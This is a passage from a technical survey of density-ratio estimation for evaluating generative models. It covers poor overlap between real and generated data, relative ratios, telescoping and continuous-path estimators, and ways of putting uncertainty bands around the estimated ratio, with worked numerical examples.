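For one or two categorical variables with plenty of samples in every category, dividing the observed frequencies is enough. Boosted trees are a good default for larger tables with up to a few hundred columns and thousands of rows. They split on one variable at a time, so the units of measurement don't matter, and they do especially well when the generative model gets only a few variables wrong. The balancing loss is the safer choice if the samples are unequal in size. If the size of the uncertainty matters as much as the estimate, the Bayesian trees are worth the extra computation, though they can underestimate sharp, local differences.

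uLSIF suits smaller problems with a few continuous variables and a ratio that changes smoothly. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) includes a one-dimensional example of this kind, with two normal distributions and 1,500 samples from each. There the typical error of *Locally Optimized Random Forests*'s uLSIF estimate was 0.139, compared with 0.355 for a classifier made of many decision trees. uLSIF is also fast and chooses its own settings. Since it relies on distances between samples, the variables need comparable scales. KLIEP has less to recommend it: it takes longer to fit, and in simulations by Volker and colleagues it tracked the true degree of misfit less closely than uLSIF did.

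For images, audio and other data with thousands of dimensions, a neural-network classifier trained with the log loss is the practical choice. It can work on the raw data, and equal sample sizes make the correction unnecessary. Awaya and colleagues say that their trees generally perform poorly beyond a few hundred dimensions, partly because splits on single variables can miss patterns that involve many variables at once. For instance, you can tell almost nothing from a single pixel about whether a face looks right. They suggest first using a neural network to compute an embedding, a shorter representation of each sample, and fitting the trees to that. The trees then estimate the density ratio of the embeddings, so the estimate misses any difference between real and generated data that the embedding discards.

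## When real and generated data barely overlap

Every estimator in the previous section learns the ratio from places where real and generated samples occur near each other. If the model is poor, there may be few such places. The true ratio at a typical real sample is then enormous, or infinite if the model can't produce anything like it, and a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly after seeing a few examples. Many different ratios are consistent with perfect classification, so the data don't determine which one is right.

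### Two normal distributions moving apart

Take again two normal distributions with variance 1, with mean 0 for the real data and mean δ for the generated data. Their log ratio is the straight line

log p(x)/q(x) = (x − δ)²/2 − x²/2 = δ²/2 − δx.

At the real mean, x = 0, the log ratio is δ²/2. This is also the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q, because x averages to zero over the real data. The last column of the table shows how many of 1,000 generated samples we expect to be closer to the real mean than to the generated mean.

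| Shift δ | Log ratio at x | Log ratio at the real mean | Density ratio there | Generated samples nearer the real mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 − x | 0.5 | 1.65 | 309 |
| 4 | 8 − 4x | 8 | about 3,000 | 23 |
| 8 | 32 − 8x | 32 | about 80 trillion | 0.03 |

At a shift of 8, the largest of 1,000 real samples is typically about 3.2 and the smallest of 1,000 generated ones about 4.8, so any threshold in the gap separates them without error. A logistic regression with its boundary at 4 estimates the log ratio as a(4 − x), where the true value of a is 8. With a slope of 4 instead, the expected log loss is still below 0.0004 per sample, compared with 0.69 for guessing, but the estimated ratio at the real mean falls from 80 trillion to 9 million. A steeper slope always fits perfectly separated data better, even beyond the true value, so the estimate depends on the penalty or on when training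 stops.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, classifiers usually estimated the ratio poorly once the Kullback-Leibler divergence exceeded about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The shifted normals reach that divergence at a shift of about 6.3.

Estimates can be poor even at smaller divergences, as their own demonstration shows. They used two normal distributions centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of one millionth. The divergence from the narrow one to the broad one is only about 13 nats. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far from the truth, and each further step toward it required multiplying the sample size. Neither the model nor the optimizer caused the error, because the classifier had the correct form and they found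 its single unknown parameter by grid search.

In high dimensions, many small errors can add up until real and generated data barely overlap. If a model shifts each of 1,000 independent coordinates by 0.2 standard deviations, the error in any one coordinate is small, but the total divergence is 1,000 × 0.2²/2 = 20 nats. The best possible classifier would then tell real from generated samples with 99.9 percent accuracy. An artefact in every generated image, such as a faint pixel pattern, can also make the two easy to separate. The true density ratio is then huge for every real image, so it doesn't show which kinds of image the model generates too rarely.

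### A ratio that stays between 0 and 2

One remedy is to compare the real data with a mixture that is certain to overlap with them. Yamada and colleagues introduced the relative density ratio for this purpose in 2013, and Xu and colleagues applied it to generative models, with an equal mixture of real and generated data as the denominator:

r(x) = p(x) / (½p(x) + ½q(x)) = 2p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Densities are never negative, so p(x) lies between 0 and p(x) + q(x), and r(x) lies between 0 and 2. If g = p/q is the ordinary ratio, then r = 2g/(1 + g). In the five-category example, the relative ratios for A to E are 0.89, 1, 1.33, 2 and 0, so even category D, which the model never produces, has a finite value. A classifier trained on equal numbers of real and generated samples estimates r(x), since r(x) is twice the probability that a sample at x is real.

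Xu and colleagues fit the relative ratio by training a neural network with the balancing loss. They replace the average over generated samples with an average over an equal mix of real and generated samples, so the denominator has data wherever the numerator does. The network's last layer keeps its output between 0 and 2.

For an overall score, they use the squared Hellinger distance between p and the mixture m = (p + q)/2:

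H²(p, m) = 1 − ∫ √(p(x)·m(x)) dx.

This distance has a ceiling. Since m(x) is at least p(x)/2, the square root is at least p(x)/√2, and its integral is at least 1/√2. The distance is therefore at most 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. It reaches this value only if q is zero wherever p is positive, which means that the distributions do not overlap at all. The true values for the shifted normals are:

| Shift δ | Relative ratio at the real mean | Squared Hellinger, P to Q (ceiling 1) | Squared Hellinger, P to mixture (ceiling 0.293) |
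|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.245 | 0.118 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 1.9993 | 0.865 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 2.0000 | 0.9997 | 0.293 |

The distance to the mixture penalizes invented data much more than missing data. When there is no overlap, 0.25 of the 0.293 comes from the region of the generated data and only 0.043 from the region of the real data. Suppose one model reproduces half of the real distribution in the right proportions and never produces the other half. Its distance is 0.034. Another model reproduces the whole distribution with half of its samples, and the other half are noise. Its distance is 0.134. The ordinary squared Hellinger distance is the same for both models. Measuring from q to the mixture instead would reverse their ranking, so both distances are worth reporting if missing data matter.

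### The experiment with shifted normals

Xu and colleagues trained the same small neural network to estimate the ordinary and the relative ratio, using 1,000 samples from each of two normal distributions. At a shift of 8, where the samples hardly overlapped, the squared Hellinger distance computed from the ordinary ratio was still far below its true value of almost 1. The distance computed from the relative ratio was almost exactly at its maximum.

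The paper attributes the error to extrapolation. The output of this type of network continues in straight lines beyond the training data, so it can be badly wrong where samples are scarce. However, the ordinary ratio didn't need to be close to 80 trillion to give a good result. A fitted ratio of 10,000 at every real sample and 1/10,000 at every generated one would have given a distance of 0.99.

The experiment is a good argument for giving the network a bounded target, but not against using classifiers, since their predicted probabilities are bounded too. The bound doesn't prevent every error. At the smallest shift, the estimated relative ratio was also far off above x = 3, where there were few samples. The choice of function that keeps the output between 0 and 2 matters as well. When Xu and colleagues tried one that approaches 2 more slowly than it approaches 0, the estimates near 2 were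 too low.

Because the relative ratio is bounded, values near 0 and 2 no longer distinguish a large discrepancy from a total one. An ordinary ratio of 100 corresponds to a relative ratio of 1.980, a ratio of 1,000 to 1.998, and an infinite ratio to 2. Converting back with g = r/(2 − r) greatly magnifies small errors when r is near 2. If an estimate of 1.99 could be off by 0.009 either way, the ordinary ratio could be anywhere from about 104 to 2,000. This matters if the next step is to correct the model by weighting its samples, because weighting works only for groups that the model sometimes produces.

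### Crossing the gap in small steps

Rhodes and colleagues tried to measure the very large ratios instead of capping them. Their telescoping method inserts a series of distributions between the generated and the real data, estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiplies the results. If p₀ is the model's density q and p_m is the real density p, then

p(x)/q(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) × p₂(x)/p₁(x) × … × p_m(x)/p_(m−1)(x).

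Each intermediate density appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. To get samples from the intermediate distributions, the method pairs real and generated samples at random and mixes each pair:

x_k = √(1 − α_k²) · x_generated + α_k · x_real,

where α_k rises from 0 to 1. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, which keeps the variance constant if it is the same at both ends. Categories can't be averaged in this way, so for those the method copies more and more of the variables from the real sample. It then trains a classifier on each pair of neighbouring sets.

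For the normal distributions with a shift of 8, we can choose the weights so that the intermediate means are 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Neighbouring distributions then differ by a shift of only 1, so the ratio between them is easy to estimate. The eight log ratios are 7.5 − x, 6.5 − x, and so on down to 0.5 − x. They add up to 32 − 8x, the correct log ratio for the original pair.

A classifier may have to estimate a ratio far from the samples it was trained on. In the same example, the step from 8 to 7 contributes 7.5 to the log ratio at the real mean, more than any other step, but its classifier was trained only on samples near 7 and 8. The log ratio here is a straight line, so a logistic regression extrapolates correctly, but a neural network might not. Rhodes and colleagues recognize this mismatch and did not find it a problem in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared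 most of their parameters, but they think it needs more study.

*Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) also objects that small errors in the individual ratios accumulate. If each of the eight log ratios is too high by 0.1, the final ratio is too high by a factor of 2.2. The paper reports that telescoping fails to learn image distributions more complicated than MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) points out that a chain with few steps leaves part of the density chasm in place, while one with many takes a lot of computation to train.

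Even so, telescoping did much better than a single classifier on test problems. In the example with the very narrow normal distribution, it was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. Rhodes and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. The tests used normal variables, for which the true value is known. A single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, whereas telescoping was accurate up to about 80 nats, in 320 dimensions.

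### From separate steps to a continuous path

With more and more steps, the chain becomes a continuous path p_t that runs from the model at t = 0 to the real data at t = 1. The sum of log ratios becomes an integral:

log p(x)/q(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt.

The quantity inside the integral is the time score, the rate at which the log density at x changes along the path. If the mean of our normal distribution moves from 8 to 0 at constant speed, the time score is 64(1 − t) − 8x, and integrating it gives 32 − 8x again. In *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021) train one network to predict the time score from x and t, then integrate its output numerically. The true time score is unknown, but integration by parts turns the squared error into a loss that involves only the network's output and its time derivative.

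Choi and colleagues compared a single classifier, telescoping and a continuous path on two-dimensional normal distributions whose means differed by 4 in each coordinate, a divergence of 16 nats, with 10,000 samples from each. The single classifier could not reproduce the range of true ratios. Telescoping with four intermediate distributions did much better, and using nine improved the estimates further, but the continuous path was the most accurate. Training takes longer as the distributions move apart, and Choi and colleagues leave open whether there is a best path between them.

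Both teams also used ratios to estimate the density of MNIST digits. Multiplying the estimated ratio by a known reference density gives an estimate of the density of the real data. The table shows the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel, where lower is better. A separate sampling procedure first estimated the constant that makes each density integrate to 1.

| Reference distribution | Reference alone | Single classifier | Telescoping | Continuous path |
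|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Neural density model | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |

With the two simple references, the single classifier either failed to improve the estimate or made it worse, while the other methods improved it greatly. The last row is the most relevant to evaluation because its reference, a neural density model, is a generative model trained on the digits. In that row, all three methods give almost the same result. The improvement over the reference is between about 11 and 22 nats per image, roughly the range in which Rhodes and colleagues found that single classifiers still work. So telescoping may add little when the generator is good.

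Later work has mostly made the continuous version faster. Choi and colleagues' loss is slow because training has to differentiate the network twice. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) avoids this for paths that start from normally distributed noise. If we hold the real sample at the end of the path fixed, the intermediate distribution is normal, and both its density and its time score have known formulas. A network trained on these time scores by least squares learns their average over all the real samples that could have led to a point x, which is exactly the time score of the whole path at x.

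On the digits, this reduced the time per training step from 347 to 58 milliseconds. The score was 1.26 bits per pixel, compared with 1.30 when Yu and colleagues reran the earlier method. The network had to predict a separate term for each dimension, because one that predicted only the total could not learn the task. The difference in scores may not mean much, since both assume that the estimated density integrates to 1. Yu and colleagues tried to check this with the same kind of sampling procedure, but its results changed wildly with the step size.

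In an evaluation, usually neither end of the path is a normal distribution. Yu and colleagues used a different path for a test with two mixtures of normals, where their method was again faster than the earlier one and about as accurate. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) proposes a criterion based on variance for choosing the path. After training, computing the integral for each new point normally requires many runs of the network. To reduce this computation, *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the integral with a finite weighted sum, whose weights can be computed once and reused for every point.

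### Moving the model toward the data

Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, estimates the ratio by working out how the model's samples would have to move to match the real data. A displacement field v assigns an arrow to each point. The method also needs the model's score s_q(x), which is the gradient of log q(x) and points toward higher density. The Stein operator combines the two:

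(A_q v)(x) = s_q(x)·v(x) + ∇·v(x),

where the last term measures how much the arrows spread out around x. If every generated sample moves a small fraction η of the way along its arrow, the log density at x changes by about −η(A_q v)(x). Liu models the log ratio as −A_q v plus a constant. The field that explains the ratio therefore also shows how to repair the model.

For the normal model with mean 8, the score is 8 − x. The constant field v = −8 moves every sample 8 units to the left, which turns the model into the real distribution exactly. It gives −A_q v = 64 − 8x, which is the true log ratio, 32 − 8x, plus a constant.

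To find the field, Liu minimizes

log[(1/n) Σ exp((A_q v)(x_i))] + (λ/2)‖v‖²

over the real samples x_i. The problem is convex if the field is a weighted sum of fixed building blocks, so there are no poor local solutions. It requires no generated samples, because A_q v always averages to zero over the model distribution. It does require the score, which some models provide but a GAN or a released file of synthetic data does not.

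Poor overlap is still a problem for a single fit. In the example, a constant field of −a makes each exponent a(x_i − 8). If all the real samples are below 8, the first term falls without limit as a grows, so the penalty determines the answer, just as it did for logistic regression. Liu's algorithm for correcting a model therefore works in small steps, estimating a field, moving the model part of the way, and estimating again until held-out data no longer show a clear difference.

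Liu used this to correct a pretrained diffusion sampler, which generates plausible parameter values for a simulator given an observation. The score was the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the sampler's output from correct samples, so 0.5, or chance level, is ideal. When the target distribution shifted but kept a single peak, the correction improved the score from 0.724 to 0.523, close to the 0.511 achieved by retraining on new simulations. When the target had two peaks, the score improved from 0.760 to only 0.573, compared with 0.510 for retraining. Small, invertible moves do not easily carry samples from one peak to another, and the algorithm stopped too early. A generator that misses a whole group of real data would probably cause the same difficulty.

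### Which methods have evaluated real generators

The relative density ratio has the best record of these methods for evaluating generative models. Xu and colleagues used it to find what was overrepresented or underrepresented in the output of several kinds of image generator and a generator of gut-microbiome data. Rhodes, Choi, Yu and their colleagues tested telescoping and time scores on artificial distributions, mutual information and density models of digits. Their digit experiments measured the overall fit without examining which digits a generator neglected. Liu corrected a generative model and checked the result with a classifier, but did not use the estimated ratio to diagnose the model's faults.

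The relative ratio is enough for most evaluations, because once a model produces something a thousand times too rarely, the exact factor seldom changes what anyone would do about it. Telescoping could be worth the extra effort for ranking several weak models, because their bounded scores can be nearly identical. For example, shifts of 8 and 20 both give a distance of 0.293, although their Kullback-Leibler divergences are 32 and 200 nats.

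## Putting uncertainty bands around the ratio

An estimated density ratio of 1.6 could mean that a model produces too little of something, or it could just be noise from small samples. An uncertainty band helps distinguish the two by giving a range of plausible ratios at each point. Its reliability depends on which sources of error it includes.

### Where the errors come from

An estimated ratio can be wrong for four reasons: the real data are finite, the generated data are finite, training the estimator involves chance, and the estimator may be unable to represent the true ratio.

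For ratios of category frequencies, only the finite samples matter. If a category has probability p in reality and q under the model, the logarithm of its estimated ratio has a variance of about

(1 − p)/(n·p) + (1 − q)/(m·q),

where n is the number of real samples and m the number of generated ones. Generating more samples shrinks the term with m but not the term with n. Category C in the five-category example has p = 0.20 and q = 0.10. With 1,000 real samples and an estimated ratio of 2, its approximate 95 percent intervals are:

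| Generated samples | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.60 to 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.74 to 2.29 |
| unlimited | 1.77 to 2.26 |

The first 10,000 generated samples bring nearly all of the benefit. Extra samples help most in regions where the model produces too few. Where the real and generated densities are equal and the two sets are the same size, adding unlimited generated samples would narrow the interval by only 29 percent.

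Two training runs on the same samples give different estimates of the ratio, because a neural network starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. Averaging several runs reduces this variation. In a particle-physics application, *Stabilizing Neural Likelihood Ratio Estimation* (2025) compared ways of doing this for a procedure with several training steps. Averaging the results of complete runs generally gave a lower variance than averaging after each step, without adding bias. Starting from a pretrained network often lowered the variance too, but generally increased the bias.

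Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, use "mismodelling" for the error that arises when an estimator cannot represent the true ratio, and "uncertainty" only for errors that would disappear with enough data. For example, a logistic regression whose only feature is x cannot represent the log ratio of two normal distributions with different variances. With more data, the fit settles on a straight line, and its band narrows around that line instead of the true log ratio.

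Generating more samples also doesn't correct the model's own faults. In *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) split the measured disagreement between generated data and reality into a statistical fluctuation, which vanishes as the model generates more samples, and a mismatch between the two distributions, which remains. The density ratio is meant to measure that mismatch, so with enough real and generated data, a good band should narrow around the true ratio, even where that ratio differs from 1.

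### Turning a loss into a posterior distribution

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior distribution over possible answers and weights each answer by its likelihood, meaning how probable that answer makes the data. The result is a posterior distribution, whose spread measures the remaining uncertainty. A density ratio has no likelihood because many pairs of densities have the same ratio. Modeling both densities would provide one, but it would also require estimating the structure the densities share, which Awaya and colleagues wanted to avoid.

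They turned instead to generalized Bayesian inference, a framework that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker published in 2016, which replaces the likelihood with a function of a loss. The loss here is the balancing loss, which is smallest when w(x) equals the square root of the density ratio. If l(w) is its value on the samples and k is the size of the smaller set, the replacement, or pseudo-likelihood, is

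L(w) = τ^(2k) · exp(−k·τ·l(w)).

A function with a low loss gets a high weight, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss counts against the prior.

This formula looks like an ordinary likelihood for data from exponential distributions. Each real sample contributes a factor of τ·exp(−τ/w(x)), and each generated sample contributes a factor of τ·exp(−τ·w(x)). Samples from the larger set get less weight, so that both sets have the same total weight. With 9,000 real and 1,000 generated samples, each real sample gets a weight of 1/9.

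As in boosting, log w is a sum of trees, here 200 of them. Each tree multiplies w by some factor γ within each of its leaves. To see how the model learns γ for one leaf, hold all the other trees fixed. Let a and b be the leaf's total real and generated weights, calculated as in boosting but with w taken from the other trees. The part of the pseudo-likelihood that depends on γ is then

exp(−k·τ·(a/γ + b·γ)).

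The prior for γ is an inverse-Gaussian distribution, which allows only positive values. With a mean of 1, its density is proportional to

γ^(−3/2) · exp(−(λ/2)·(1/γ + γ)),

where a larger λ concentrates the prior more tightly around 1. Both exponents contain one term in 1/γ and one in γ, so multiplying the two expressions only changes the coefficients. The result is another inverse-Gaussian distribution, with mean

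√((λ + 2kτa)/(λ + 2kτb)).

If λ were zero, this would be √(a/b), the same correction that boosting makes. The prior pulls it toward 1. By default, λ is 1,000, five times the number of trees.

In the leaf from the boosting example, a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and k = 1,000. If w is 1 elsewhere in the sum and τ = 1, the mean of γ is √(1,400/1,200), or about 1.08. Squaring this moves the estimated ratio to 1.17, well short of 2, but other trees can add to the correction.

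Awaya and colleagues apply this prior to γ in half of the trees and to 1/γ in the other half, so that it favours neither direction. Across all the trees, the prior on log w at any point is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance 1/5. The log ratio is twice log w, so the prior gives 95 percent probability to ratios between about 0.17 and 5.8. Moving an estimate far outside that range takes strong evidence.

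### Sampling the trees

The shapes of the trees are uncertain too, so the algorithm changes them at random as it goes. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which visits possible answers about as often as the posterior distribution considers them probable. Each round goes through the 200 trees and does the following for each one:

1. Remove the tree's contribution from w.
2. Propose to split a leaf, merge two leaves, or change a splitting rule, each with probability one third.
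3. Accept or reject the proposal by comparing how well the old and new trees fit the data, taking into account a prior that favours small trees.
4. Draw a new γ for each leaf from its inverse-Gaussian distribution.

At the end of the round, the algorithm draws a new temperature. The prior on tree shapes gives the top node of a tree a 95 percent chance of splitting, each node one level down a 24 percent chance, and each node two levels down an 11 percent chance. The inverse-Gaussian calculation has an exact answer, so the comparison in step 3 can average over all values of γ without guessing them.

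Awaya and colleagues discard the first 2,000 rounds, which may still depend on the starting point, and keep the next 1,000. Each kept round gives a complete function w, whose square is one plausible density ratio. The 95 percent credible band at a point x runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 1,000 ratios there.

### What sets the width of the band

Doubling the temperature τ has the same effect in the exponent of the pseudo-likelihood as doubling the sample size, so τ directly affects the width of the band. An ordinary likelihood has no such setting. Methods for choosing τ exist, including one that adjusts it until the intervals contain the truth as often as they should, but Awaya and colleagues considered them hard to adapt to such a flexible function and such slow sampling.

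They gave τ a gamma prior instead, so its posterior given w is also a gamma distribution. With plenty of data, τ settles near 2/l(w). Half of the minimum loss is Σ√(p(x)q(x)), which measures how much the two distributions overlap, so 1/τ estimates that overlap. τ would be about 1 for a perfect model and about 1.13 in the five-category example. With this prior, users don't have to choose the temperature, but it depends on the distance between the distributions and not on the accuracy of the intervals. Simulations are therefore needed to check whether the band is the right width.

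The width also depends on k, the size of the smaller set. With 500 real samples, k is 500 whether the model generates 500 samples or 4,500. The reasoning is that a precise estimate of q helps little when the estimate of p is rough. By the variance formula for categories, the extra 4,000 generated samples would reduce the standard error by about 25 percent in a small region where the densities are equal. The pseudo-likelihood does not account for this reduction, so the band is conservative. Once the generated set is as large as the real one, generating more samples can still improve the estimate, but only more real data will narrow the band much.

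### How often the intervals contain the true ratio

Awaya and colleagues first checked interval coverage on two one-dimensional normal distributions, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5. They simulated 50 data sets for each sample size and counted how often the intervals contained the true log ratio. Between −2 and 2, where samples were plentiful, the posterior was centred on the true value. Coverage was closer to the stated level with 2,500 samples per group than with 500. Results for groups of 500 and 4,500 resembled those for two groups of 500, as expected if the smaller group determines the intervals' width.

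The 20-dimensional tests used the three scenarios from the accuracy comparison, plus one in which the two distributions were the same. When the distributions were the same or differed only by a global shift, the intervals were conservative, containing the true ratio more often than the stated level. Coverage was much closer to that level for the location shift, in which only one component moved. When the distributions differed in dispersion, the intervals were too narrow and coverage fell below the stated level, particularly with 9,000 samples in one group and 1,000 in the other.

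The likely reason is the Bayesian trees' bias toward a ratio of 1, which probably also made them less accurate than boosting in this scenario. A credible band measures how much the sampled functions differ. If they all share the same error, the band doesn't show it.

Even so, the intervals were usually right about the direction of the difference. Awaya and colleagues counted how often an interval for the log ratio excluded zero on the wrong side, which would indicate that the model produces too little where it actually produces too much, or the reverse. This was rare in every scenario, including dispersion. Intervals generally excluded zero on the correct side more often as the true log ratio moved away from zero.

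Suppose the true ratio is 4 and the interval runs from 1.8 to 3.1. The interval misses the true value but correctly shows that the model produces too little. Pulling an estimate toward 1 tends to cause this kind of error, because it makes a difference look smaller without reversing it. An interval entirely above 1 is therefore better evidence that the model underproduces something than of how large the shortfall is. This might not hold for a tiny underproduced group inside a large overproduced one, since a leaf that contains both gives them the same correction.

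### Refitting on resampled data

Alternatively, the bootstrap works with any estimator. It draws n samples with replacement from the real data and m from the generated data, refits the ratio, and repeats this a few hundred times. At each point, the middle 95 percent of the fitted ratios form the band. If the generator is available, fresh samples from it can replace the resampled generated data. Each repetition should include every step of the original analysis, such as choosing the number of trees, or the band will leave out the variation from the skipped steps. Like the Bayesian bands, bootstrap bands can miss the estimator's bias, since an estimator that shrinks its ratios toward 1 does so in every repetition.

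People often train the same neural network several times on the same data, with different random starting weights. The spread of this seed ensemble reflects only the randomness of training. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that, for ensembles of generative networks, resampling the training data adds the uncertainty from finite data. Neither approach, they note, reliably captures a poor choice of architecture, because every member has the same one. The same reasoning applies to networks that estimate a ratio.

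An ensemble that varies only the random seed misses the variance due to the data, which can be larger than the variance due to training. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compared two sets of 50 networks on a prediction task. All networks in one set had the same target values, while each network in the other had newly simulated values. With fewer than 5,000 data points, the randomness of the data contributed more variance than the randomness of training. Many evaluations of generative models use fewer real samples than that.

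Resampling can also go wrong if the estimate is an average. The ATLAS Collaboration (2024) estimated density ratios between simulated particle collisions in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* by averaging ensembles of 500 networks, each trained on a bootstrap sample. Training them took about 4,000 GPU hours. To find the uncertainty of the average without training more networks, the collaboration resampled the 500 trained networks and averaged them again.

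Shyamsundar (2025), in *Comment on "An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS"*, argued that this misses all of the uncertainty from finite data. The 500 networks derive from one data set, so any peculiarity of that data set affects them all, and resampling the networks can't reveal it. A simpler example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 100 from a million data points. Shyamsundar drew 1,000 bootstrap samples, added a little noise to each sample's mean to imitate training randomness, and averaged the results. Resampling those 1,000 means gave a standard error of 0.0032, but the true standard error is 0.1. The final estimate was 4.96 and the true mean was 5, so the error of 0.04 was more than ten times the reported standard error but less than half the true standard error.

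The formula for the variance of the average makes the mistake clear. For N data points with variance σ², M bootstrap samples, and training noise with variance s², it is approximately

σ²/N + σ²/(N·M) + s²/M.

Resampling the finished networks estimates only the terms divided by M, so with enough networks the reported uncertainty would approach zero, even with very little data. The individual bootstrap means had a spread of about 0.1, which was the correct uncertainty, but averaging divided it by √1,000. Shyamsundar suggests either using an ordinary bootstrap without averaging or repeating the whole procedure, including the averaging, for every bootstrap sample. The ATLAS measurement probably changes little, because this source contributed only a small part of its total uncertainty.

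### Wifi ensembles

Benevedes and Thaler avoid most of this retraining by treating the networks as fixed and measuring the uncertainty only in how to combine them. Their model for the log ratio is

log r̂(x) = w₀ + w₁·f₁(x) + … + w_M·f_M(x),

where each f is a trained network and each w is a single number, unlike the function w(x) in the balancing loss. They call the method a "wifi" ensemble, after the products w_i f_i. It has four steps:

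1. Train M networks to estimate the log ratio, either on bootstrap samples of the training data or on separate parts of it.
2. Freeze the networks and fit the M + 1 weights to a second data set.
3. Calculate how much the fitted weights would vary from one such data set to another.
4. Convert this into a standard error for the log ratio at each point x.

For the fit in step 2, let s(x) be the estimated log ratio. The weights minimize

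E_P[exp(−s) − s] + E_Q[exp(s) + s],

which is smallest when s is the true log ratio. The loss is convex in the weights. Step 3 uses the "sandwich" formula C = V⁻¹UV⁻¹ for the covariance matrix of the weights. V measures how sharply the loss curves at its minimum, and U measures how much its slope varies with the choice of samples. A slope that varies a lot moves the minimum around, but less so when the curve is sharp. The variance of the log ratio at x is then the sum of f_i(x)·C_ij·f_j(x) over all pairs of functions, with f₀ = 1 for the constant. If we used one indicator per category instead of the networks and the constant, this would give exactly the variance formula for categories.

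The formulas assume that some set of weights reproduces the true log ratio closely enough that any remaining mismodelling is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. They also assume that the second data set was not used to train the networks. This means splitting the real data between the two steps, although Benevedes and Thaler saw no loss of coverage when they used the same data for both.

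One test of the intervals used two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0.1 and −0.1, with the weights fitted to 25,000 samples from each. Ten ensembles of each size were trained, and the weights of each ensemble were refitted 300 times. With only two networks, the intervals contained the true log ratio too rarely. Coverage improved with more networks and was close to the stated level with 16. It was nearly the same whether the networks had trained on bootstrap samples or on separate parts of the data.

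In a harder test with simulated particle jets, the true ratio is unknown, so Benevedes and Thaler used their estimates to infer what share of a mixed sample came from quarks rather than gluons. Bootstrap ensembles of 32 networks gave intervals with approximately the right coverage. Ensembles trained on separate parts of the data did clearly worse, perhaps because each network had too little data. A plain average of 32 networks gave a biased estimate, and its intervals, which ignored the uncertainty of the ratio, missed the true share far too often. Fitting the weights therefore improved both the estimate and its intervals.

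Adding networks eventually does harm, because the formulas assume many more samples than weights. When Benevedes and Thaler estimated mixture shares for the normal distributions, ensembles of 32 networks had a bias about as large as their random spread, and correcting for it restored most of the lost coverage. These results make wifi ensembles a good choice for image generators with tens of thousands of real test images. They deserve less trust with a few hundred real samples, where the Bayesian trees or a full bootstrap are safer.

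### Bands that hold everywhere at once

All of these bands are pointwise, meaning that a 95 percent band should contain the true ratio in 95 percent of data sets at any one point chosen in advance. A simultaneous 95 percent band has to contain the true ratio at every point at once in 95 percent of data sets. *Improving Kernel-Based Nonasymptotic Simultaneous Confidence Bands* (2024) uses this definition for unknown functions in general.

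The difference matters when someone searches a band for places where it excludes 1. In their study of gut-microbiome generators, Awaya and colleagues computed intervals at 411 real test samples. If a generator were perfect and each interval had exactly 95 percent coverage, we would expect 411 × 0.05, or about 20, of the intervals to exclude 1 by mistake. If the intervals were also independent, the chance of no false exclusions would be less than one in a billion.

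Intervals at nearby points aren't independent, because their estimates share leaves, kernels or network features. Benevedes and Thaler warn that a band missing the true ratio at one point will often miss it at neighbouring points too. The expected number of false exclusions is still about 20, but they may come in clusters, with none in most data sets and a hundred in a few. Thirty neighbouring intervals that all exclude 1 may therefore amount to a single false alarm. When Awaya and colleagues compared two random halves of the same real data, none of the 411 intervals excluded 1, which fits the conservative coverage they found in simulations where the two distributions were the same.

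The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of points. For an overall error rate of 5 percent, each of the 411 intervals needs a confidence level of 99.988 percent. If the errors are normally distributed, each interval must extend 3.84 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96, which makes it almost twice as wide. The required percentiles are too extreme to read off from 1,000 posterior draws, because fewer than one draw in 16,000 should fall beyond each end.

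A less conservative correction uses the dependence between points. It measures how far each posterior or bootstrap draw of the log ratio lies from the average of all draws, in standard deviations at each point, and records the largest absolute deviation for each draw. If c is the 95th percentile of these largest deviations, the simultaneous band is the average plus or minus c standard deviations. The value of c may be not much above 2 when the log ratios at different points are strongly correlated, and it approaches 3.84 when they are nearly independent. A thousand draws are enough because the method requires only the 95th percentile of the largest deviations.

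Bias can still shift such a band away from the true ratio. *Exhaustive goodness-of-fit via smoothed inference and graphics* (2020) addresses this for a related estimator that is biased in general but unbiased when there is no difference. It simulates data without a difference and builds the simultaneous band around the value the estimated function should have in that case. For a density ratio, one can do the same by shuffling the labels "real" and "generated", refitting the ratio, recording the largest standardized deviation of the log ratio from zero, and repeating this several hundred times. If the largest standardized deviation in the original estimate is greater than 95 percent of the recorded values, this is evidence that the two distributions differ somewhere. It is weaker evidence of where they differ, because a smooth estimator can spread a real difference into neighbouring areas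 where none exists.

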